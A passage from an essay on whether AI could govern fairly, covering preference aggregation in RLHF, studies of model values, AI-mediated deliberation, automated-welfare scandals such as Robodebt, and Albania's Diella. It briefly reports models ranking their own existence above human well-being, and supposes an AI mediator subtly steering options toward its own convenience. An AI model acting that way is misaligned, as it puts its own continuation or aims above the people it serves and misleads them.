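The raters could also misrepresent their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 110 points to C's 100 and B's 90. If the other 45 then pretended to like C best, C would win with 145 points, although all 100 raters actually prefer B to C. People paid to compare chatbot answers have little reason to do this, but lobbyists would have plenty of reason if the comparisons determined who received a benefit.

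The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model has to score millions of answers with the same set of numbers, which can make its rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can score one answer below another that every rater likes less.

Many developers also take a majority vote among the raters on each pair of answers before training the reward model. Training then acts like a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many other options each one beats. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A would win. Whether the public gets A or B may therefore depend on a step that engineers regard as cleaning the data, and they may not notice that it changes the voting rule.

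### Strong feelings held by a few

When someone chooses between two options, her choice shows which one she prefers, but not how much the difference matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time, but a few may never find out how they could afford college.

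Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss, which they call distortion. They divide the average welfare people would have under the best possible policy by the average under the policy a method learns. The method's distortion is the largest such ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no welfare is ever lost, while a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the welfare they could have had.

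The proof that some loss is unavoidable relies on a small group with strong feelings. Suppose a ministry is choosing among fifty ways to assess 100 claimants. Only one has no timed test, and it is worth 1 unit of welfare to each of the 20 claimants with hand conditions and nothing to the other 80. Each of the other forty-nine is worth nothing to the 20 and 0.1 units to each of the 80. The option without a timed test therefore produces 20 units of welfare in total, and any other produces 8.

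The ministry asks each claimant to compare one pair of options. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently the more they care. If the 20 claimants with hand conditions pick the untimed assessment 99.3% of the time, their formula implies that the other 80, who hardly mind it, reject it only about 62% of the time. About 20 of the first group and 30 of the second would then choose it, which is half of the total. Comparisons between any two of the other assessments also split evenly, because nobody prefers either. The ministry gets the same result for every pair, so it cannot identify the one option that would do 2.5 times as much good.

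Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^-β) / (1 − e^-β), where β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. When β is 5, as in the example, this limit is about 2.5. The limit rises as people become more consistent, because those who hardly care then pick the option they prefer almost as reliably as those who care a great deal.

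RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit, especially when engineers require the trained model to stay close to the original. A newer method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit. It looks for a random mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average. In the cycle about the ministry's extra money, it would choose the payment 36% of the time, therapy 30% and the doctor's visit 34%. A chatbot can easily vary its answers in this way, but a ministry that did so would have to tell claimants that they had lost their therapy in a random draw.

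These figures describe the worst possible populations, and losses in ordinary ones may be much smaller. The figures still matter for an AI administrator, because the populations that produce the worst losses contain a minority with a great deal at stake, and governments routinely deal with such minorities.

The ministry could ask people how much they care, but this would encourage them to exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues describe less direct methods. Under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons reveals far more than asking for one. Response time can also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to choose quickly when they feel strongly. But a claimant who answers slowly because she can barely use a keyboard might seem not to care.

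Even a government that knew exactly how strongly everyone felt would have to decide what counts as fair. Suppose one policy gives everyone 2 units of welfare, while another gives half the public 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, so a government that maximizes total welfare has no reason to prefer either. A government that multiplies people's welfare together prefers the equal policy, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Adding welfare up also assumes that a unit means the same for everyone, which no measurement can establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous to favour whoever has the most extreme preferences. For example, a man who passionately hates his neighbours should not get his way just because they only mildly want to be left alone.

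A government can sometimes avoid combining people's preferences by treating groups differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns what to give people in each of several groups, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning served everyone from the same mixture.

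The same approach could help the 20 claimants with hand conditions, because their own comparisons would almost all favor the untimed assessment. This works only if the ministry has already recorded who has a hand condition, because the designers must specify the groups in advance. It also works better for assessments than for decisions everyone must share, such as the total budget.

### Whose values models express now

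Developers have so far trained models without first settling how to combine people's values, and researchers have tried to find out whose values the models ended up with. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues gave models 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The answers of one OpenAI model trained with human feedback showed more than 99% approval of President Joe Biden, though Americans were deeply divided over him. That model is long obsolete, but the result showed that training on human feedback could replace a range of opinions with a single one.

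More recent measurements cover countries outside the United States. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three leading models on ten personal dilemmas with survey answers from ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey answers, by 0.76 points on the study's scale. The gap was widest in Nigeria, at 1.85 points. In Japan, the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, apparently because the models relied on an old stereotype of the country.

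The bias was stronger for dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and it reversed for those about authority at work. Using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, and had no effect on GPT-5.4's. A ministry therefore could not correct the bias just by translating its questions.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers 101 questions in thirteen combinations of country and language. Like this audit, it uses the 2017 to 2022 round of the World Values Survey as its standard of comparison, and some people will have changed their minds since then. Similar assumptions could affect both advice on a marriage and decisions about public money, though the two are very different. A benefits system built on individualist assumptions might assess a Nigerian claimant as though she lived alone, and overlook the relatives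 who depend on her.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied what AI models seem to value when they are not answering on anyone's behalf. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders. The larger models' choices fitted a single scale of value well. Cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events. In certain cases, models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

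These results show a pattern in answers to forced choices, where a model that had to reply "A" or "B" could not reject a silly question. They don't show how the model would act in office. The hundred citizens in the ministry's example have no consistent ranking as a group, so a model that consistently ranks payment, therapy and doctors' visits must contradict a majority of them on at least one pair of options. A ministry might find the model's firm answer reassuring even though the public never agreed on it.

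Mazeika and colleagues then tried to change a model's values to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside its training. The result suggests that engineers can give a model values that a public body has chosen. But the assembly was simulated, so no citizens had deliberated or agreed to anything. Other simulated publics have disagreed less than real people do, and a model trained on one might learn a consensus that doesn't exist.

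### Keeping disagreement visible

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and other computer scientists and philosophers, argues that AI developers should treat combining people's values as a problem of collective choice. Arrow proved that social choice theory cannot supply a perfect rule, but developers can use it to identify which rule a training method follows and what that rule tends to get wrong. The public could then debate whether to use Borda or Copeland instead of leaving the choice to whoever prepares the data, though the theory will not settle who should make that choice.

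Some researchers would rather report disagreement than resolve it. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to write a short list of statements that together represent a population's opinions. In an ordinary vote, people choose among options somebody has already drafted, but the model can write a new statement to suit a particular group. The model also estimates how strongly each person would agree with each statement.

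The method guarantees proportional representation. If ten statements represent 1,000 claimants, each statement is assigned to 100 of them. There should then be no other statement that every member of a group of 100 would rate above some level while rating their own assigned statement below it. A hundred claimants with hand conditions who agreed about the timed test would be just enough to qualify for this protection. If the list had five statements, they would need 200 members. Whoever sets the length of the list therefore also sets how large a minority must be to be guaranteed representation.

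The guarantee holds only if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts agreement perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) built a working version, PROSE, in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*. PROSE's results depend on how closely a real model approaches that ideal. Even with a perfect list of ten opinions, the ministry would still have to settle on one budget.

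*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a single model could reflect many people's values. An "Overton-pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A "steerable" model faithfully adopts whatever perspective someone specifies. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

All of these suit an adviser better than an administrator. A minister could learn a lot from a fair account of every reasonable view on disability tests, although somebody must decide which views are reasonable. But a claimant needs a single decision. If 64% of the public would accept her claim, a distributional system would accept it 64% of the time, and her income would depend on chance. A steerable system could apply one perspective to every case, but someone with the authority to choose that perspective would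 have to do so first.

These aims may not need special technology. One approach combines a general model with several smaller ones trained to reflect particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present many views. However, in *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests about health, instructing ordinary models to reflect different values worked better than combining them with community models.

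### The Habermas Machine

People may also change their minds when they hear one another, which could make their preferences easier to combine. In the ministry's example, 33 citizens rank therapy first, the doctor's visit second and the payment last. If 16 of them came to prefer the payment to the doctor's visit, the payment would beat the visit by 51 to 49. The payment already beats therapy, so the cycle would disappear.

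Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to help groups find common ground. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with 5,734 participants, who discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage in small British groups.

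Each participant writes an opinion. The system drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. Participants then criticize that statement, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the system on earlier groups' ratings so that its statements would win as much approval as possible. Social choice theory still applies to the system, because it uses a voting rule. But participants can read the chosen statement and object to it, which raters in ordinary RLHF cannot do.

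Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas people who only shared their opinions did not move closer to agreement. The revised statements also featured dissenting views prominently, which is a good sign for people like the claimants with hand conditions, whose objection might otherwise be averaged out.

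The experiment shows that AI can help people write a statement they accept, which is easier than making a decision they accept. A group might agree that assessments should respect people's dignity but leave open whether the money for this should come from therapy or the monthly payment. Training a system to win approval encourages it to produce statements that leave such choices open. Fish and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this problem, because they found that one alternative would produce vague, inoffensive statements.

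The participants also didn't have to live with the outcome, since their discussion did not set the minimum wage. People may be less willing to compromise when their own wages are at stake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little research has examined how well language models do this kind of work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which deliberation depends. Two people who read a machine's summary of each other's views may come to agree more without ever speaking to each other.

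An AI administrator that mediated the discussions whose conclusions it carried out would help form the preferences it was supposed to follow. It might phrase one option slightly more attractively in every group because that option was easier to administer, and nobody in any single group would notice. A separate mediator would be safer, especially if outsiders could compare its drafts with what the participants originally wrote.

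## What happened when governments let software decide

An AI administrator would sometimes decide wrongly even if the public agreed on its aim, and the people it hurt would need a way to make the government notice and correct the mistake. Governments have let software settle benefit claims, or choose whom to investigate, for more than a decade. Most of this software was far simpler than today's AI, and some of it did little more than divide one number by another. Its failures are better evidence of how governments respond when people tell them an automated decision is wrong, and reveal little about how well a modern system would judge a claim.

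### False debts in Australia

In 2015 the Australian government created a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover benefit overpayments going back to 2010. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the government mostly had tax records of annual income. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", dividing the annual total evenly between the 26 fortnights.

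Suppose a student has no earnings for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 that year, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the calculation implies that she should have received $450 less in each fortnight she was out of work. The government then demands $5,850, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

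Income averaging is reliable only for people whose pay stays the same all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the inquiry's expert on the method points out that this condition rules out many people who don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a false result, because the academic year and the tax year begin at different times.

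The department wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct its figures. Anyone who missed the letter, or could not find payslips from five years earlier, could receive a debt based on the average. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its height the automated scheme started about that many cases every week.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

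The software did the division correctly. The fault lay with the rule and with the officials and ministers who adopted it and kept it for four years. Automation made the harm much larger, because nobody could have applied such a rule by hand to so many people.

### Why the warnings failed

The inquiry was a royal commission, which can compel people to give evidence. Its commissioner, the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal sent to ministers left this out. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

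Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous appeals while the scheme was running. But these rulings were unpublished, and each applied only to the person who had appealed. The department could have challenged them to get a ruling that settled the question for everyone, but it accepted each one and kept averaging other people's incomes.

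The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and did not stop it. Holmes found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, but *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she also criticized the office itself.

Claimants then went to the Federal Court with the help of legal aid lawyers. In the first case, the department cancelled the woman's debt before a judge could rule on it. In the next, it conceded in November 2019 that the debt had no legal basis. The government announced that month that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to the inquiry's own summary, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

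Australia's government was therefore able to correct individual mistakes for years without correcting the rule that caused them. Each successful appeal ended a case that might have forced a wider change. A system that quickly and politely reversed its decision for anyone who complained could have the same effect, because people who never complained would still have to pay.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

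For years, when the Dutch tax authority found a small mistake in a parent's claim for childcare benefit, it demanded the whole year's money back. A mother who could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the fees might have to repay €10,000. In December 2020, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") found that parents had been almost powerless against the authority. The government has since recognized tens of thousands of them as victims.

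The software in this case was more like modern AI. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model, trained on earlier claims, to score new ones for the risk that they were wrong. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand but could not see why the scores were high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

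However, officials, not the model, decided that a parent had to repay everything, following a harsh reading of the law. In one of the best-known episodes, in 2014, they stopped payments to more than two hundred families because they suspected the families' childminding agency of fraud. The software made people without Dutch citizenship more likely to come under suspicion, but the repayment rule and the officials' assumptions about fraud caused most of the harm.

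As in Australia, someone inside the government gave an early warning. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that it had treated those families wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August. Later, parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

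Going to court helped Dutch parents much less than it helped people in Australia. Robodebt had no legal basis, so the Australian government had to give in once a judge was about to examine it. The highest Dutch administrative court agreed with the tax authority's reading of the law until October 2019, so parents lost case after case. Two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking about the cases, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party won the general election. Voters were also weighing many other issues, including the pandemic, and could not vote on childcare benefits separately.

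### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to compare people's benefit claims with their employers' records. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the system could spread these evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When the figures disagreed, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within ten days, the system recorded that they had committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefits, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state could take this money from their wages and tax refunds.

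The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. The review covered only people accused of fraud, so 93% is not the error rate for everything the system did. Some of these people may have been overpaid by mistake, but fraud requires intent, and a person who does not answer a questionnaire may not have seen it.

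A larger review, completed in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which a person had taken some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the people helped. Their involvement still left thousands of false accusations. Rymon summarizes an argument by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that policymakers wrongly expect a person and a machine to combine their strengths automatically. The combination can even do worse than either would alone.

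The agency's officials were responsible for treating silence as fraud, and the system's designers were responsible for building software that did this without checking whether anyone had read the questions. An official could have phoned the claimant and learned in a few minutes that she had not. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In July 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million, but by then some of the people it had accused had gone bankrupt.

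### Finding faults before anyone relies on a system

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model meant to choose which welfare applications city staff should investigate. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the experiment in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025, after an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The designers used 15 characteristics and left out obvious ones such as nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, and they consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the whole idea.

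Amsterdam's model had learned from the results of earlier investigations. In tests, it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, even though it had no direct information about nationality. The designers gave different weights to the cases in the training data, which reduced the bias. The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and this time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It was also no better than the city's staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam ended the project in late 2023.

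Here the fault was in the software, or in the data behind it, and the officials behaved well. They measured the bias before relying on the model, and dropped the project after spending hundreds of thousands of euros on it. They could do this because they had decided in advance what would count as failure, and because the city already had another way to select cases. A government that had dismissed its investigators would have found it harder to abandon the model.

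Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. People with more than a 66% chance of working for at least 90 days in the next seven months would go into the top group. Those with less than a 25% chance of working for at least 180 days in the next two years would go into the bottom group. The AMS meant to concentrate its most expensive support, such as training, on those in between.

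Doris Allhutter and colleagues analysed the plan in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). In the version of the model the AMS published, each characteristic added to or subtracted from a score. Being a woman subtracted 0.14, and having a health impairment subtracted 0.67. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so someone with an otherwise even chance of finding work would have about a 34% chance if they had an impairment, and about 31% if they were also a woman.

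The AMS replied that its model only described how employers already treated people. That may be correct, and an agency could use such information to give more help to the groups employers avoid. The rule for distributing support was more questionable than the statistics, because it gave less training to people with the worst prospects. A woman whom the model wrongly placed in the bottom group might miss a course that would have got her a job. Her continued unemployment would then make the prediction look correct, and nobody would discover the mistake. AMS counsellors could overrule the model, but they would have needed time and a reason to doubt it.

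The Austrian data protection authority stopped the plan in August 2020, before the service could introduce it nationally, and a long legal dispute followed.

### Human decisions are often worse than they look

These failures would be a weaker argument against AI government if officials made as many mistakes without software. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The applicants' cases were not identical, but they are unlikely to have differed that much. An applicant who was refused may never learn that another judge would probably have let her stay.

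An algorithm can also do better than judges at a carefully defined task. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail decisions in New York City, where judges had to decide which defendants to release before trial based on whether they were likely to return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases to predict who would return. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on some judges being stricter than others. They took the defendants released by lenient judges, had the model pick which of them to jail as well, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

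In a simulation of bail decisions, using a predictive model could have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

This is strong evidence that judges misjudge risk, though no court applied the model to real defendants in the study. The study does not address whether people could get the model's mistakes corrected. A defendant wrongly kept in jail would have no chance to prove that she would have come back. The model also had a clear target, because court records show whether a defendant appeared, while no similar record could prove that the Dutch tax authority was wrong to demand €10,000 from a mother over €300.

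### Albania's AI minister

Albania is the best-known case of a government giving an AI system a political title. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister for public procurement. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he promised it would manage and award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Rama explained the idea's appeal. He said Albania is a country of cousins, while technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals.

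Enio Kaso, who led Diella's development, described a smaller role in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). He said his agency planned to have Diella help draft the terms of tenders, suggest who would be eligible to bid and estimate a maximum price. The human who accepted its suggestions would always be responsible for them. Such a system would be an adviser, but an eligibility rule it suggests can exclude a company just as effectively as a decision.

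Diella began as a digital assistant on the government's website, and that still seems to be most of its work. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in a November 2026 video message, the avatar claimed to have had more than 3 million interactions with citizens and helped issue over 160,000 documents since January 2025. It described procurement reform as a task that lay ahead. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) had noted that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. It is therefore unclear whether Diella has decided any tenders.

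Earlier AI politicians also did less than their publicity suggested. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* found no sign that the man who promoted Alisa for the Russian presidency ever tried to register it as a candidate.

The presidential decrees that appointed Rama's government made him responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those provisions, arguing that the president had invented a new kind of ministry. The court rejected their request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November.

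Albania's Constitutional Court did not rule on whether an AI system may be a minister. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the majority held that the decrees set no general rule that it could review and that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring a dispute about constitutional powers. The court also found that Diella never joined the cabinet, because it is a platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. The official who legally holds a power remains responsible for using it, whatever software is involved. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions may not use technology as an excuse to avoid responsibility, and must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

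This helps a company that loses a tender unfairly, since it will always have an official to challenge. But the ruling also lets the government present Diella as a minister without meeting the conditions for having one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's view that the rules on ministers' eligibility and conflicting roles do not apply to Diella, because it is only a program. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human being who carries political and legal responsibility, and that calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image.

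Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews, which cites an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, and authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. As of August 2026 there were no indictments, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

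Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If that is true, incorruptible software would not have solved the problem, because it can rank bids correctly and still be useless to a bidder who is too frightened to complain.

The actor who provided Diella's face and voice has sued the government, saying she agreed to their use only for the website's assistant. Ta Nea reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue. The government denies misusing the actor's likeness.

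Bulgaria's Ministry of Innovation and Digital Transformation gave AI a more modest role in June 2026, when its minister, Ivan Vassilev, launched an informal advisory council made up entirely of AI systems, beginning with a humanoid robot called Robert. BNT's *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* (2026) reports that the council cannot make decisions and that people remain responsible for all of them. Someone harmed by a bad policy can therefore still blame the minister. But advice can mislead, and the public would have difficulty tracing its influence unless the ministry published the council's recommendations.

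### If governments no longer needed people

Every correction so far depended on people with some power over the government. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could weaken this power even if voting rights stayed the same. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and officials to carry out orders. A government that treats too many people badly risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. These risks give it reasons to listen to people even if the constitution doesn't require it to.

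If AI systems did most of the work, the state could collect its revenue from the companies that owned them and use machines to police the streets and run its offices. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that anyone plans to oppress the public. Each ministry might automate because it saves money, and each company because its competitors do. But a government that no longer depended on people's cooperation would lose less by ignoring them, so it would have less reason to spend money on finding and correcting its mistakes. People would also find it harder to regain their influence, because the wealth and institutions they would need would increasingly depend on AI too.

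Governments funded by oil offer a partial comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that a government with enough oil revenue does not need to bargain with taxpayers.

In both the Australian and the Dutch benefit scandals, government lawyers had written memos warning that something was wrong, and those memos later helped to prove what officials had known. An automated ministry might have nobody to write such a memo, but it could keep complete records of its decisions. These would be better evidence than any memo, provided that outsiders were allowed to read them.

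But many of Robodebt's victims were unemployed, or had been when they claimed, so they could hardly threaten the government by refusing to work. They won because the law gave them rights, legal aid lawyers took their cases and a court was prepared to hear them. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but governments are notoriously afraid of upsetting them because they vote. If laws and votes can protect people whose labour the state does not need, they might keep protecting everyone after automation.

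Kulveit and colleagues could answer that unemployed people and pensioners benefit from other people's power. Judges' rulings and election results count because officials, police officers and soldiers carry them out, and most of those people have parents who draw pensions or friends who have lost a job. If machines replaced these workers, a ruling in a claimant's favour would be effective only to the extent that the machines followed it. This is a good answer, although it concerns a state far more automated than any that exists. Machines might also follow court rulings more reliably than the Australian department followed its tribunal.

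The timing of automation may matter more than its extent. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, with strong courts and a fund that saves much of the oil money for later generations. A country whose citizens had secure rights before AI took over most of the work might keep them too. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so a state that did not need its citizens for these things might turn out differently.

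## What an AI administrator aligned with the public's values would have to do

Before engineers could align an AI administrator with the public, someone would have to decide whether it should act on what people ask for, what they would ask for if they knew more, what is good for them, or what they think is right. These can lead to different decisions.

Suppose an AI administrator runs the health service for a region of 200,000 people and is considering closing a rural hospital. Closing it would save $40 million a year, or $200 per resident. In a reliable poll, 70% of residents favour the closure. But 8,000 people who live near the hospital would wait 12 minutes longer for an ambulance, and many of them are afraid.

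### What residents say they want

An administrator that followed people's stated preferences would close the hospital, because 140,000 residents want it closed and 60,000 do not. The 8,000 hardly affect this result. Even if all of them object, leaving them out of the poll would raise support for closure only from 70% to 73%. The main problem with following stated preferences is that someone who would save $200 counts as much as someone who might die waiting.

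The administrator could look at what people do instead of what they say, but it might draw the wrong conclusions. Most of the villagers might already drive past the hospital to have planned operations at a larger one, yet still value it for emergencies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel points out that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so it reveals little about how they value help in rare events such as emergencies. He adds that people sometimes want things that harm them or others, and that those who have always had little may learn to ask for little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that a system cannot learn people's values from their choices alone.

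### What they would want if they knew more

Many supporters of the closure may think that ambulances will arrive as quickly as before. To reverse the majority, more than 40,000 of these supporters would have to change their minds on learning about the 12 minutes. The administrator could find out whether that many would by explaining the facts to a random sample of residents and asking them again.

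Someone can also know all the facts and reason well but still have cruel or selfish aims, as Gabriel notes, following David Hume. A resident who fully understands what the villagers stand to lose may still prefer the $200.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

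He wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear people's wishes were, rather than just follow the majority. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused wish of 60%. He gave no formula for this, but the villagers' fear could outweigh support for the closure among people who had barely thought about the hospital, even though the villagers are only 4% of the region. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. That would favour keeping the hospital open, though less clearly if it meant closing something else.

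Yudkowsky was writing about the future of humanity and wanted a few background rules, not decisions about individual hospitals. But at either scale, the more the imagined people differ from the real ones, the less the real ones can object. He saw this danger in human politics, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thought that different precautions apply to a superintelligent machine. But an AI administrator would hold a politician's office, and villagers protesting outside the hospital would have no more reason to believe it than to believe a politician. Yudkowsky was unsure of the idea and said he might scrap it within a year.

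### What is good for them

An administrator that served people's interests would weigh how the closure would affect their lives. Suppose the longer waits would cause five more deaths a year. If the administrator spent the savings on cancer screening that prevented twenty deaths a year, closing the hospital would be better for the region's health. If it cut taxes instead, five more people would die each year so that everyone could have $200. The poll may not have specified how the savings would be used, although the decision largely depends on that.

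Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accept that it includes health, security, education and relationships. An administrator that served these interests would also not help people harm themselves. But knowing people's interests is not enough to decide when one person may lose so that another gains. Gabriel gives the example of punishing an innocent person to prevent violence, which might be in a society's interest but would still be wrong. The screening programme raises the same problem. It saves more people than the longer waits kill, but the five who die all come from the same few villages, and no one was required to consult them.

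### Principles that people with different morals could accept

Gabriel favours principles that people could accept for their own different reasons. He does not think that designers should look for the true moral theory and build it into machines, because people reasonably disagree about morality and would have somebody else's theory imposed on them. Human rights are one candidate, since they have supporters in many religious and philosophical traditions. Designers could also use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and consider what rules people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be.

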